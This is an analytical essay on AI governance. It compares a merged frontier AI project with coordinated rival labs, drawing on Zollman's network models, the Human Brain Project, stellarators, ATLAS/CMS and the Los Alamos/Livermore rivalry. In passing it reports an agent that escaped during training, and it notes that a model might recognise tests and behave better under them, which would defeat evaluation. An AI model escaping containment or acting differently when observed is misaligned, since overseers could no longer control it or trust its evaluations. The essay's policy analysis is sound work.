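This may be hard to do. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A system that only predicts, such as LawZero's proposed Scientist AI, might reach the limit as soon as an agent with the same perplexity, even though LawZero expects its system to be much safer. The other tests would have to distinguish between the two.

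OpenAI also wants passing the first limit to depend mainly on whether people can monitor the model. Companies already do much of this monitoring by reading the model's written reasoning, and a standard that rewarded the technique would deepen their shared dependence on it. A standard that required only evidence of control, and let companies decide how to produce it, would be better for pluralism but harder to apply consistently.

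Constantin points out that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Amodei has a partial answer to who would check. According to The Indian Express, he wants every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment during training and in the finished model. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic will do this unilaterally, and Altman has said that OpenAI will too.

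Embedded evaluators could make it harder to hide a new capability, which would help companies trust each other enough to slow down. They might also help a working alignment method spread. Other developers have little reason to believe a company that says it has solved alignment, but they might believe outsiders who watched the training. Evaluators can't make anyone slow down, though. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

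In Amodei's second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He warns that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A merger would also need political support, so this obstacle is little reason to prefer one.

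The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would test models before release. Companies would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days in advance, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The tests would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The leading AI companies would pay for the body, but Hassabis wants its board to include independent experts and people from the open-source community, Fortune (2026) reports.

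Testing at release would leave every company free to choose its own alignment method, but it would come too late to prevent some dangers. The agent that led OpenAI to pause escaped during training, and the cyberattacks that worried Amodei also took place before any release.

### Who would write the rules, and who would enforce them

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. This is a concern for alignment as well as business. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote the standards, they might ask for evidence that suits their own similar methods and that a laboratory with an unusual approach couldn't provide.

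Gomez's objection is a good reason to give outsiders a real say in the standards, including researchers who think the large companies' methods will fail. It is not an argument for an exclusive project, which would be a monopoly backed by law.

Others think the voluntary rules are too weak. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race. Even if every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

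In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Under their proposal, developers would at first keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks and accept independent oversight.

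Containment rules make a failed alignment method less dangerous without reducing the number of methods developers can try, and they don't require anyone to know which method is best. But they would do little to slow a race. They would also protect people only while developers kept their models contained, and companies would eventually want to sell those models.

Stronger enforcement would make a cartel of companies more harmful, so a public authority should have the final say. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. It is uncertain whether the United States will create one. In July the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan similar to Hassabis's, but by September President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes". A government that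 won't give an agency the power to block one model seems even less likely to close all the companies and hand their work to an international project.

### A cautious public competitor

Governments could also add a safety-focused project of their own without closing anyone else's. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances. According to the UChicago Harris summary, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful.

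This is compatible with their finding that more competitors make the race riskier, because a public project could commit itself to safety and would not have to take risks to please investors. The project would presumably have to be a serious competitor, because companies have no reason to change their plans for a laboratory they expect to stay years behind. But if a government built it mainly to keep up with the companies, it would just add another competitor to the race.

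An additive project couldn't enforce a slowdown, so it would work best alongside a common limit that bound everyone, including the project itself.

### What is hardest to get without a merger

A common limit on speed would be harder to check than a ban on outside development. Governments would mainly have to detect large training runs elsewhere to enforce an exclusive project's monopoly. To enforce Gan's rule, they would have to know how each company divided its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making models more capable, all of which use the same chips. Companies would also have an incentive to describe capability research as safety research, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In a merged project, management could decide how to divide the computing power itself, and no part of the project would gain a commercial lead by cheating.

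This is probably a merger's biggest advantage over coordination. Hadshar and Davidson suggest two compromises that would capture some of it. In one, a central project would do only the first stage of training and the safety testing, and share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would train them further and sell access to them. The companies could use different alignment methods in this further training, but their models would all inherit any flaw in the original, and nobody could try a method that required building the model differently from the start.

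The other compromise would keep the companies fully separate but require a central body's approval before any of them trained a significantly more capable model. Each company would still decide how to align its own model. Inspectors would mainly have to look for large training runs, as they would under an exclusive project. Companies could still race between approvals by improving their algorithms, so the central body would have to keep adjusting its limits.

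## How a single institution narrows its methods

Managers who can divide a joint project's computing power between safety and capability research can also divide it between alignment methods, and a method that gets none will soon disappear. Even if nobody wants to narrow its methods, a project that begins with several can end up with one through a series of decisions that each seemed sensible.

### How methods disappear

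Committees that vote on budgets tend to drop methods that only a minority believes in. Suppose 30% of experts in a field think an unusual method is worth funding. If four companies each pick a head of research at random from the whole field, the chance that at least one supports the method is 76%. If a joint project picks a nine-member budget committee in the same way, the chance that a majority supports the method is only about 10%. The committee could reserve some money for methods that most of its members doubt, but it would have to defend that spending to its government sponsors every year.

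Frontier-scale trials are expensive, which makes early choices hard to reverse. If the project can afford one such trial a year, the committee will probably give it to the method with the best results on small models. By the next year, that method has been tested at full scale and engineers know its faults, while its rivals still have only their small-scale results. Choosing it again looks prudent, even if the first choice was nearly arbitrary. After a few years, the favoured method has far more evidence behind it, but nobody has learned anything new about the others.

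An obvious way to save money is to have every team build on the same base model, the product of the first stage of training. All the teams would then inherit that model's flaws. The project's engineers would also write their testing and monitoring software for that model, so a team whose method needed a different one would have to write much of its own software. Its results would also be hard to compare with other teams' results. Even a director sympathetic to the method might decide that supporting it was too much trouble.

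Career incentives also narrow an institution's methods. Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists spread out across methods, but they could win the prize only by being right. An institution's leaders hand out promotions long before anyone knows who is right, so an ambitious researcher has good reason to join the team they favour. At present, a researcher who loses an argument about methods can move to another company or found one, but an exclusive project would be the only place to do frontier work.

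Secrecy keeps out people who might notice flaws in the favoured method. In their MAGIC proposal, Hausenloy and colleagues want the project to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. Their reason is serious, since a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much more powerful. But the people who vetted the research would also control how much outsiders learned about the method's failures. Secrecy between teams could preserve some variety by making it harder for them to copy each other, but the leadership would still see everyone's results and could close the teams that disappointed it.

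A ban on outside frontier training removes the last chance to correct the mistake of rejecting a good method, because only the institution that rejected it could run the full-scale trial that might show that it works.

### Why a well-informed group can settle on the worse option

A group can make this kind of mistake even if everyone in it is honest, reasons correctly and has no boss. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) showed how, using a model that two economists had devised. In the model, people repeatedly choose between two options, A and B, such as two drugs or two research methods.

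1. Everyone knows that A succeeds 50% of the time. B succeeds 50.1% of the time, but people know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
2. Each person starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. Anyone above 0.5 uses B, and anyone below 0.5 uses A.
3. In each round, everyone tries their preferred option 1,000 times.
4. Everyone sees their own results and their neighbours' results, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
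5. The rounds continue until everybody uses A or everybody is almost certain that B is better.

If a person sees B succeed k times in m tries, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds she gives to B being better by

(0.501 / 0.499)^(2k − m)

Suppose three people in a group of six prefer B, with beliefs of 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55. Each tries it 1,000 times and gets 490 successes, where the average would be 501. Even though B is better, three people will together do this badly or worse about 12% of the time.

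| Belief that B is better, before the round | After seeing only one's own results | After seeing all three sets of results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

If everyone sees everyone's results, all three users of B switch to A, and the three who already preferred A become more confident. Using A teaches them nothing about B, so the group never discovers that abandoning B was a mistake. Suppose instead that the same six people form a ring in which users of A and B alternate, and each person sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours. Each user of B then sees no results for B except her own. All three keep using B, and later rounds may make up for the bad luck.

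A possible example comes from medicine. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings had come from contamination. He had used a stain that poorly shows *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of stomach ulcers. In the usual account, his study led most researchers to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and few looked at it again for about 20 years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually showed that the idea was right, and won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

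Zollman found that groups with fewer connections are more likely to settle on the better option but take longer to do so. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) repeated his simulations with many other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that the delay can be very long. With 100 people, a fully connected group settled on the better option 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. A group connected in a ring succeeded every time but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long.

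The benefit of fewer connections also disappears when the problem is easier. In groups of six, the ring's advantage falls to about two percentage points if B succeeds 51% of the time, and to almost nothing at 53%. It also shrinks when the group is larger or everyone collects more data in each round. Limited communication therefore helps only small groups that have little data and must choose between nearly equal options.

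Alignment research at the frontier has few teams and very few full-scale trials, so it may be this kind of problem. But nobody knows how much the methods differ in merit, and Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a community can't usually find this out in advance. They consider cutting communication a poor remedy in any case, and would rather have people keep testing the option that currently looks worse. In a related model, people mostly choose the option with the best record so far but sometimes try the other one. Less connected groups do better than fully connected ones when people try the other option 5% of the time, but fully connected groups do better at 35%.

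Sharing results is therefore dangerous mainly when everyone acts on the same conclusion. In the group of six, a person who started with a belief of 0.6 would have dropped only to 0.54 after seeing all the bad results, so she would have kept using B. In a joint project, a director whose own belief had fallen to 0.49 could tell her to stop. Companies that published all their findings would be almost as well connected as teams in a joint project, but none could order the others to stop.

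Zollman's 2010 version of the model, as Rosenstock and colleagues describe it, shows that a group can also avoid hasty agreement if its members start with beliefs that are hard to shift. A company that has built its tools and hired its staff around one method is stubborn in roughly this way. Such stubbornness is useful only up to a point, because people who are both stubborn and isolated may never agree.

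Rosenstock and colleagues don't think such models can show how many connections a real community should have. They do trust one result that appears in many different models: groups do better when their members disagree for a while before settling. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reaches the same conclusion about teams in general.

### The Human Brain Project

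The European Union's Human Brain Project is a useful test of these mechanisms because it narrowed its methods in public. The European Commission selected it in January 2013 as one of two research "flagships", each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate the human brain on a computer. The project also promised new treatments for brain diseases and new kinds of computers, and planned to involve more than 240 laboratories.

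*Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014), written by two neuroscientists who had joined the project, describes what went wrong. The Commission had given nearly all decision-making power to one university and three lead scientists, two of whom worked there. In 2014 the project's executive board revised its plans for the second, larger phase, ending research on non-human primates and restricting experiments mainly to human brain imaging and catalogues of brain structure. It also announced that it would dissolve the programme on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour. All 18 of that programme's lead scientists resigned.

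That left neuroscience in the project mainly with simulations and a huge database. Frégnac and Laurent thought simulations were essential to modern science but could explain the brain only if researchers used them to test precise hypotheses. The project had no such hypotheses. The new plan looked to them like a costly expansion of Markram's earlier attempt to simulate part of a rat's brain.

In an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (7 July 2014), neuroscientists wrote that many laboratories had refused to join the project at the start because of its "focus on an overly narrow approach", and that others had since left, which narrowed it further. An institution can also lose its variety in this way, as people who disagree with the leadership stay away or leave and the remaining members find it easier to agree with it.

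More than 800 scientists eventually signed, pledging not to apply for the project's partnership schemes unless the Commission met their demands. This was a serious threat because the Commission was to provide only about €430 million for the core project. Scientists elsewhere in Europe were supposed to raise most of the rest from other funders, and the project also wanted their data.

According to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, the project's boards first proposed that the leaders of the 13 scientific subprojects elect the executive committee for terms of up to three years. Zachary Mainen, who had helped to organise the letter, objected that the project should represent all its members and outside neuroscientists. His objection applies to any institution that has already narrowed its methods, because the leaders of the programmes it closed no longer have a vote.

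A mediation committee of 27 scientists then reviewed both sides' arguments. All but two agreed with the critics on almost every point, Scientific American reported. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the mediators found that Markram sat on every body that made or carried out the project's decisions, and that he appointed members of the management team. They also warned that losing the cognitive neuroscientists undermined the project's aim of combining and checking "multiple approaches". Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) adds that the mediators wanted the directors to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals.

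The project changed its governance before the mediators' report came out in March 2015. On 26 February its board of directors voted to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* reports that a 22-member governing board took over the committee's decisions and that Markram called the mediators' recommendations "constructive". Changing the science took longer, and in September researchers were still waiting for the new board's revised strategic goals, according to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015).

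The budget and the concentration of power over appointments clearly narrowed the project's methods. Secrecy probably mattered less, although Frégnac and Laurent worried that some partners had not seen the 180-page draft of the next agreement. Outside research was still allowed, which may be why the critics succeeded. They had jobs, laboratories and grants that the project didn't control. In an exclusive AI project, the people best able to criticise its methods would work for it, and a boycott by outsiders would do it little harm.

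Some of the critics had an interest in the outcome because they had lost funding or expected to. The project's troubles also don't prove that every large institution narrows its methods. The other flagship, which studies graphene, had a similar budget but put the leaders of all its subprojects on the executive board, and Frégnac and Laurent say it caused little controversy. The lack of controversy is weak evidence about how many methods it pursued, but it suggests that size alone was not the problem.

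Europe's mistake also did limited damage to brain research as a whole. Frégnac and Laurent note that the apparent size of Europe's investment had encouraged the United States and China to start well-funded programmes with different priorities. If the Human Brain Project had been the world's only large-scale brain research programme, its executive board's cuts would have applied to everyone doing that research.

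### ITER and the stellarator

The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are together building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The project left its members free to pursue other designs. Hausenloy and colleagues mention it alongside CERN as too costly and complex for any one country to replicate.

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Part of the field comes from a large electric current running through the gas, and a sudden collapse of that current can damage the machine. A stellarator avoids this problem by producing almost the whole field with twisted magnets outside the gas, but these magnets are much harder to design and build. The two designs could therefore fail for different reasons.

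Germany helps pay for ITER through the European Union, but it also runs the world's largest stellarator, Wendelstein 7-X, which began operating in 2015. Japan, an ITER member, built a large machine of the same family. Neither country needed ITER's permission. If the plasma current turns out to make tokamaks impractical as power stations, there will already be years of stellarator results and people who know how to build the machines.

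An additive AI project could leave its members the same freedom to try other methods, but the comparison depends on what a small trial can show. Wendelstein 7-X cost a small fraction of what ITER will cost, and it can test how well a stellarator holds hot gas without producing useful power. Some alignment methods may also be testable on a small scale, and a country could learn most of what it needed from a modest model. Others may work on small models but fail on the most capable ones. A country that has already spent most of its AI budget on the joint project would gain little from the freedom to try those methods.

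### Competing companies also converge

Fusion researchers had mostly abandoned the stellarator long before ITER existed. In the late 1960s, Soviet scientists reported much better results from tokamaks than anyone had achieved with other designs. Princeton, where the stellarator was invented, soon converted its main stellarator into a tokamak, and most of the world's laboratories turned to tokamaks too. These laboratories were backed by different governments, some of which were enemies, but they drew the same conclusion from the same results without any central committee directing them.

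The ulcer researchers had no common director either, which is the best objection to blaming narrow methods on central institutions. The objection is stronger still for AI companies, because they have customers. A company whose alignment method makes its model slower or less useful will lose sales to one whose method does not, and will be tempted to copy its competitor. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that competition favours unsafe systems because connecting a model to the internet and giving it more computing power make it more attractive to buyers. The leading companies' methods already have a lot in common.

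Rankings can have a similar effect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how AI researchers chase top scores on popular tests, which bring them money and reputation even when the scores are a poor measure of how a model performs in real use. They doubt that a better test would solve the problem. Some researchers have designed tests to encourage new approaches, but media attention can lead people to chase scores on those tests too. If a joint project chose between its teams by their test results, the teams would have the same incentive to chase scores.

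Separate organisations rarely converge completely on the same methods, although a merger would destroy less variety than its opponents fear if companies are converging anyway. Germany and Japan kept working on stellarators when most others had stopped, and Marshall and Warren could look for bacteria without first persuading a world authority on ulcers. Among AI developers, LawZero can work on a system that companies have little reason to sell, as long as its donors keep funding it and nobody forbids the experiments.

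Companies will also tend to converge on whatever method sells, and a publicly funded project on whatever method its leaders believe in, so the two may not settle on the same one. A project that works alongside the companies could therefore add an approach that the market would not support, even if it pursued only that one.

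## Rival teams in one programme: particle physics and nuclear weapons laboratories

The funders of a public programme can pay for two teams with different leaders, so the programme doesn't have to depend on one group's judgement. Particle physicists and American nuclear weapons designers have both worked this way for decades. The physicists use a second team mainly to check measurements, while the weapons designers used theirs mainly to produce different designs.

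### Two detectors on one accelerator

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons at a few points around a 27-kilometre ring. Two detectors, ATLAS and CMS, each surround one of those points and record the debris. Both are general-purpose, built to find almost any new particle the collisions might produce. CERN's *The LHC experiments* calls having two independently designed detectors "vital for cross-confirmation". No other accelerator reaches the same energies, so if the LHC had only one detector, nobody elsewhere could repeat its measurements.

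Until the 1970s, most experiments were cheap compared with the accelerator, so several groups could use the same machine and check each other's results at little extra cost. The LHC's detectors are far more expensive, at roughly half a billion Swiss francs each in materials. But the accelerator cost several billion, so a second detector added only about a tenth to the total cost.

The two teams share the accelerator, the theory that predicts what ordinary collisions look like, and some of the software that simulates them. Their physicists learned from the same textbooks, often in the same university departments.

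The detectors are very different. ATLAS has eight superconducting magnet coils, each 25 metres long, according to Live Science's *What is the ATLAS experiment?*, while CMS is built around one large cylindrical coil. The teams also chose different materials for measuring the energy of particles and wrote their own software to analyse the results. A calibration error in one detector is therefore unlikely to be repeated in the other.

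Each team elects its own leaders. ATLAS has more than 5,500 members, most of whom work for universities and institutes around the world. Those institutes and their governments also paid for most of the detector. If CERN's management lost faith in ATLAS, it couldn't simply move the staff and the money to CMS.

### The Higgs boson

In July 2012 both teams announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964. Until then they had officially kept their unfinished results from each other, although rumours circulated. CMS also fixed its rules for selecting collisions before looking at the new data in the region where the Higgs might appear, to stop physicists from adjusting the rules, perhaps without realising it, until a signal emerged. Keeping the teams apart prevents a similar problem, since a team that knows its rival's answer may stop looking for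 mistakes once its own answer matches.

The CMS Collaboration (2012), in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV*, reported a mass of 125.3 GeV and a significance of 5.0 standard deviations. A proton has a mass of just under 1 GeV. ATLAS reported 126.0 GeV and 5.9 standard deviations. The 0.7 GeV difference was smaller than the two measurements' combined uncertainty of about 0.9 GeV.

Significance measures how surprising the data would be if the particle didn't exist. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. Both teams had accepted this standard long before they had a result to defend, and each met it with its own data.

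### The particle that wasn't there

In December 2015 both teams reported more photon pairs than expected at a combined mass near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what the new particle might be. One of them, *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), gives both teams' figures.

| Team | Mass of the excess | Local significance | Global significance |
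| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS | 750 GeV | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| CMS | 760 GeV | 2.6 | At most about 1.2 |

Local significance is calculated as if the physicists had been interested in that mass all along. Global significance accounts for the many other masses at which an excess would have excited them just as much. For ATLAS, this raised the probability that chance alone would produce such an excess from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90.

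The agreement between the teams still looked impressive, but they carry out hundreds of kinds of search, so an unlikely coincidence will sometimes turn up. Once ATLAS had picked out the mass, CMS's local significance was arguably the more relevant one, and it corresponds to odds of about 1 in 200. Multiplying this by 1 in 90 gives roughly 1 in 18,000, but that figure covers only one kind of search.

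In 2016 ATLAS collected nearly four times as much data and found no significant excess at that mass, as it reported in *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016). CMS found none either. The apparent signal had been a statistical fluke in both detectors. Neither team had to retract a discovery, because neither result had reached five standard deviations.

A second team is best at catching mistakes specific to one detector or one analysis. In 2011 CDF, an experiment at the Tevatron accelerator near Chicago, reported an excess of events near 145 GeV. DØ, a rival experiment on the same accelerator, found no such excess. CDF later traced much of its excess to how it had calibrated its energy measurements and estimated the background. More data from the same detector would only have made the mistaken signal look stronger.

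A second team also makes flukes less likely to survive, but it can't eliminate them. Both teams saw the 750 GeV excess, which disappeared only when they collected more data. If both had relied on a theory that predicted too few ordinary photon pairs, more data wouldn't have helped, because both would have seen an excess that became more significant as they collected more. Likewise, two alignment teams that share a false assumption can make the same error, and more data can make them more confident in it.

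### A second weapons laboratory

The United States began its nuclear weapons programme with one design laboratory, Los Alamos in New Mexico. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon, and in January 1950 President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was doing too little work on it, so he and his allies in the Air Force pressed for a second laboratory.

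Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, were the main opponents of a second laboratory. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, explains that they changed their minds partly because one had become easy to start. The physicist Ernest Lawrence already had a site at Livermore, California, where he was building a giant accelerator. The accelerator never worked well, and the Commission cancelled it in 1952. Young physicists from Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory had also used the site to prepare a successful experiment for a nuclear test in 1951, and they could staff the new laboratory.

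Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 employees and a planned budget of $600,000. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), its purpose was to compete with Los Alamos by working on deliberately different designs. But Hacker, who was Livermore's historian, writes that the laboratory had no precise mission and was at first supposed to support Los Alamos. Officials therefore probably planned less of the rivalry than later accounts suggest.

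Livermore's designers tried ideas that Los Alamos had passed over, and their first designs failed. Tests in 1953 and 1954 produced explosions so small that some observers called them "fizzles". Los Alamos scientists were delighted, according to *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman 2023), an article published by Los Alamos. They were still annoyed that the press had credited Livermore with a hydrogen bomb test that Los Alamos had carried out.

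A committee that rewarded recent results might well have closed Livermore at this point. But even before its designs began to succeed in 1955, the laboratory had more than a thousand employees and a budget of $14 million, double the previous year's.

In 1956 Teller told a naval conference that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile. Bruce Goodwin, a later head of Livermore's weapons programme, says in Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* that this meant a warhead between a tenth and a twentieth of the size others thought possible. The Navy deployed Livermore's small warhead on its Polaris missiles in 1960.

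### What the rivalry produced

The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies credit the rivalry with much smaller and lighter warheads, which opened up new military options, and with safety improvements such as explosives that are harder to set off by accident. Each laboratory also had people who could find serious flaws in the other's ideas. When Livermore was developing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, Los Alamos showed that the concept wouldn't work.

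It is hard to say how much of this progress came from having two laboratories. The National Academies' committee relied on discussions with laboratory experts and its members' experience, and had no comparable single-laboratory programme to study. The Soviet Union founded a second weapons laboratory in 1955. The military also wanted new warheads, and Congress was willing to pay for them. *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis's doctoral thesis on the two laboratories, attributes their different strategies partly to military demand and partly to an informal rule against duplicating each other's work.

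That rule may have been as important as the competition. Two laboratories competing for the same contracts could easily have produced two versions of the same safe design. As the newcomer, Livermore had to offer something Los Alamos didn't.

One laboratory can also pursue two designs. During the war Los Alamos worked on one bomb that fired a piece of nuclear material into another and a second that compressed its material with explosives. In 1944 its scientists found that the first design wouldn't work with plutonium, and Oppenheimer moved much of the laboratory to the second, which a small group had already been developing. That group had been able to continue because the director allowed it, whereas Livermore didn't need the permission of Los Alamos's director.

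The rivalry also gave the weapons laboratories a reason to keep proposing new weapons, because they won contracts by offering better ones. The headline of a 2011 article about Livermore, *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*, makes the same point. If rival alignment teams won computing power by building the most capable model, they would bring back the race that a joint project was supposed to end.

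### Checking each other without nuclear tests

The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, when it stopped testing. Until then, designers could explode a warhead to find out whether it worked. The laboratories now have to judge ageing warheads from computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and the records of old tests.

They now review each other's work much more often. The National Academies describe a process, created in 2008, in which the director of one laboratory asks a team at the other to assess his weapons:

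1. The director specifies which questions about a weapon's safety, reliability or effectiveness the team should examine.
2. The team builds its own computer model of the weapon and runs its own simulations.
3. It reports directly to the director who asked for the review.
4. The director considers the report together with his own designers' response when he writes his annual assessment of the weapon.

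Neither laboratory gains or loses funding because of the result. Current and former directors told the committee that this was an important reason for the process's success. Separate "red teams", which Congress made compulsory in 2003, challenge the assumptions behind each laboratory's annual assessments. They include people from both design laboratories and from Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons.

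The two design laboratories deliberately use different computer programs and different models of how plutonium behaves. If their simulations agree, both laboratories have more confidence in the result, and if not, they look for the reason. Comparing their plutonium models settled some long-standing disagreements. The laboratories can work independently on the same computer. Bartman describes how the two laboratories and Sandia shared Livermore's Sierra supercomputer equally while each developed its own simulation programs.

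Outsiders sometimes find what both insiders and rivals have missed. At Sandia, internal reviewers overlooked a mathematical error in a safety system, and a British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found it. In another case, someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it.

The National Academies found few cases in which these reviews had led to a major change of course, and no clear case in which one had missed a problem. The second finding offers only limited reassurance, because without nuclear tests some missed problems would be very hard to discover. The committee thought the greatest benefit might come before the reviewers arrive, since designers often notice their own mistakes while preparing to explain their work.

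Reviewers can also be wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists concluded that a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, was unsafe and advised against building it. According to Washington Monthly, they were mistaken, and Los Alamos took the criticism badly. The motive that makes rivals look hard for faults can also make them see faults that aren't there.

Open competition has caused even more resentment. In the contest to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting attended by the officials funding the work. The criticism improved both designs, but the teams had no chance to answer it privately first, and the meeting caused bad feeling that remained in 2015. Congress cancelled the programme before anyone had built a prototype.

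### What made the rivalry real

Both pairs of teams had separate leaders, protected budgets, separate instruments and a common standard of proof.

| Condition | ATLAS and CMS | Los Alamos and Livermore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate leadership | Each team elects its own leaders | Each laboratory has its own director |
| Protected budget | Many institutes and governments pay | Congress supported competition |
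| Separate instruments | Different detectors and analysis methods | Different simulation programs and physics models |
| Common standard of proof | Usually five standard deviations | Nuclear tests until 1992 |

Good intentions can't keep teams in one project independent without separate leadership and money. Sandia once had two design teams, one in New Mexico that worked with Los Alamos and one in California that worked with Livermore. In the 1990s they were independent enough to review each other's work, although they belonged to the same laboratory. By 2015 their shared management had made the California team's work part of a single programme spread across both sites.

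Independent checking is also easy to cut when it seems slow. In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately reassessed every part of the W76 warhead. The exercise helped set up later reviews, but the weapons programme didn't repeat it, because smaller, less formal reviews seemed less cumbersome.

Two teams' instruments can become more alike even if both teams survive. The National Academies have reported a concern that staff moving between Los Alamos and Livermore, along with pressure to share programs and methods of analysis, could erode the laboratories' independence. Each of these changes saves money or spreads good ideas, so the loss of independence is hard to notice. For teams like these, sharing hardware is much less dangerous than sharing the model used to interpret the results.

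Rivals also need similar expertise to understand each other's work well enough to criticise it. Los Alamos and Livermore can review each other's nuclear designs in depth. Sandia has no American counterpart with the same range of knowledge, and the committee found that outside experts only occasionally took part in Sandia's reviews of individual components.

The teams must also keep building things. Los Alamos and Livermore haven't held a full design competition since 1992, and in 2015 the National Academies warned that within about a decade nobody at either laboratory would have hands-on experience of designing and testing a nuclear weapon. They recommended regular competitions, perhaps one every five years, in which teams would build a prototype that would never enter the arsenal. Each would involve a few dozen laboratory staff, with more in the first year. A rival team that only writes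 studies can still criticise the favoured design, but it may not be able to take over if that design fails.

### Where the comparison with alignment fails

Alignment has no agreed test of success. Nuclear weapons designers could learn from a test, within a fraction of a second, whether their bomb had worked, and even Livermore's supporters couldn't deny its failed tests. Good test results don't settle whether a model is aligned, so if one team said that a rival's model was unsafe, the project's director might be unable to tell whether the criticism was correct or a repeat of the dispute over the W88 warhead.

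The weapons laboratories since 1992 are a closer comparison, because they too must judge something they can't fully test. But they can check their simulations against the records of more than a thousand explosions, while alignment researchers have no such records for systems more capable than people. Plutonium also behaves the same way whether or not it is observed, but a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave better during it.

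For the same reason, more data may not settle an argument about alignment. Physicists showed that the 750 GeV excess was a fluke by collecting four times as many collisions, but running more tests on a model that recognises tests would mostly produce more misleading evidence.

Cost is another difference. ATLAS and CMS share the accelerator, the most expensive part of their work, so adding a second team was fairly cheap. Two alignment teams can similarly share a data centre, but if each needs its own frontier training run, the second team could cost nearly as much as the first.

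Failure was also easier to survive in weapons testing. Livermore could learn from its fizzles because a weak explosion at a test site didn't stop anyone from trying again. An alignment team can learn from a failed model only if the model stays contained and somebody notices the failure.

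## Designs for keeping rival alignment teams inside a joint AI project

Several proposals for a joint AI project would give its alignment teams some of what kept Los Alamos and Livermore independent, but none would give them all of it. The proposals differ mainly in what a team can still do after its superiors lose faith in its method. A team can carry on if it has its own money, computing power and model, but not if it has only a place on the organisation chart.

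### Independent laboratories under an umbrella

Bengio's network of non-profit laboratories is the loosest design. The laboratories would operate in several democracies, independent of any government. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set their safety standards, and it might also pool computing power and part of the funding. Each laboratory would presumably choose its own staff and alignment methods.

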